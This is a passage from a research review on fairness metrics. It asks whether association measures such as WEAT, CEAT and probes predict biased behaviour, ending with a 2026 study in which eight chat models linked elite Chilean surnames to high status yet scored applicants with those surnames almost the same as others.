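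When the WEAT score was zero on word2vec, the system still performed about 0.1 better on stereotyped sentences (on a scale from 0 to 1). A score of zero therefore doesn't indicate fairness, despite the strong correlation on pronouns.

### Contextual models and the choice of test data

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa to resolve pronouns or to predict people's occupations from their biographies. They trained some models on the original data and others on data altered to reduce gender bias. They then compared several measures of biased behaviour with CEAT and with a probe trained to predict gender from the model's vectors.

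CEAT explained at most 8% of the variance in any measure of behaviour for occupations and up to 36% for pronouns, a correlation of about 0.6. The probe explained up to 84% for pronouns. After the researchers retrained only the final layer of each pronoun system on the original data, CEAT explained almost none of the variance, while the probe still explained more than 70% for most measures.

CEAT and the probe are hard to compare fairly because only the probe used the same data as the test of behaviour. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated an experiment of this kind but took the internal measure from a different dataset, the share of variance that the measure explained fell to 2.5%. A measure can therefore track behaviour well on one set of sentences and fail on another, much as WEAT did with different word lists.

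### Status associations and decisions in 2026

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measures association in chat models by what they say when a prompt forces them to guess, without using vectors. The study gave eight models Chilean surnames and asked them to divide 100 probability points among possible levels of university prestige and types of secondary school. The score was the average number of points for high-status answers.

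The study used ten surnames associated with the elite, ten common ones and ten rare ones. Elite surnames are often uncommon, so the rare names help separate status from frequency. All eight models gave elite surnames more high-status points than rare surnames, so rarity alone doesn't explain the association.

The models then scored fictional applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant appeared with different surnames but identical qualifications.

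| Model | Extra status points for elite over common surnames | Difference in decision score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −0.034 |

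The surname made little difference to the decisions. For five models, the results rule out an average effect larger than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. Gemini and Claude are the clearest examples of a strong association with almost no effect on decisions.

The correlation between association and decisions is much less informative. Across the eight models, it was 0.20 using raw decision scores (95% interval roughly −0.59 to 0.79) and −0.19 using the standardised effects in the table, so even the sign depends on the scale. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.07. When decisions hardly differ between surnames, any association measure has little to predict, as the attenuation formula implies.

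These applicants had clear evidence of their qualifications, and most prompts told the models how to weigh it. Associations might matter more when the evidence is limited. The study did not include two planned checks, repeating the test in English and testing whether repeated runs agreed, because it exceeded its small budget for them.
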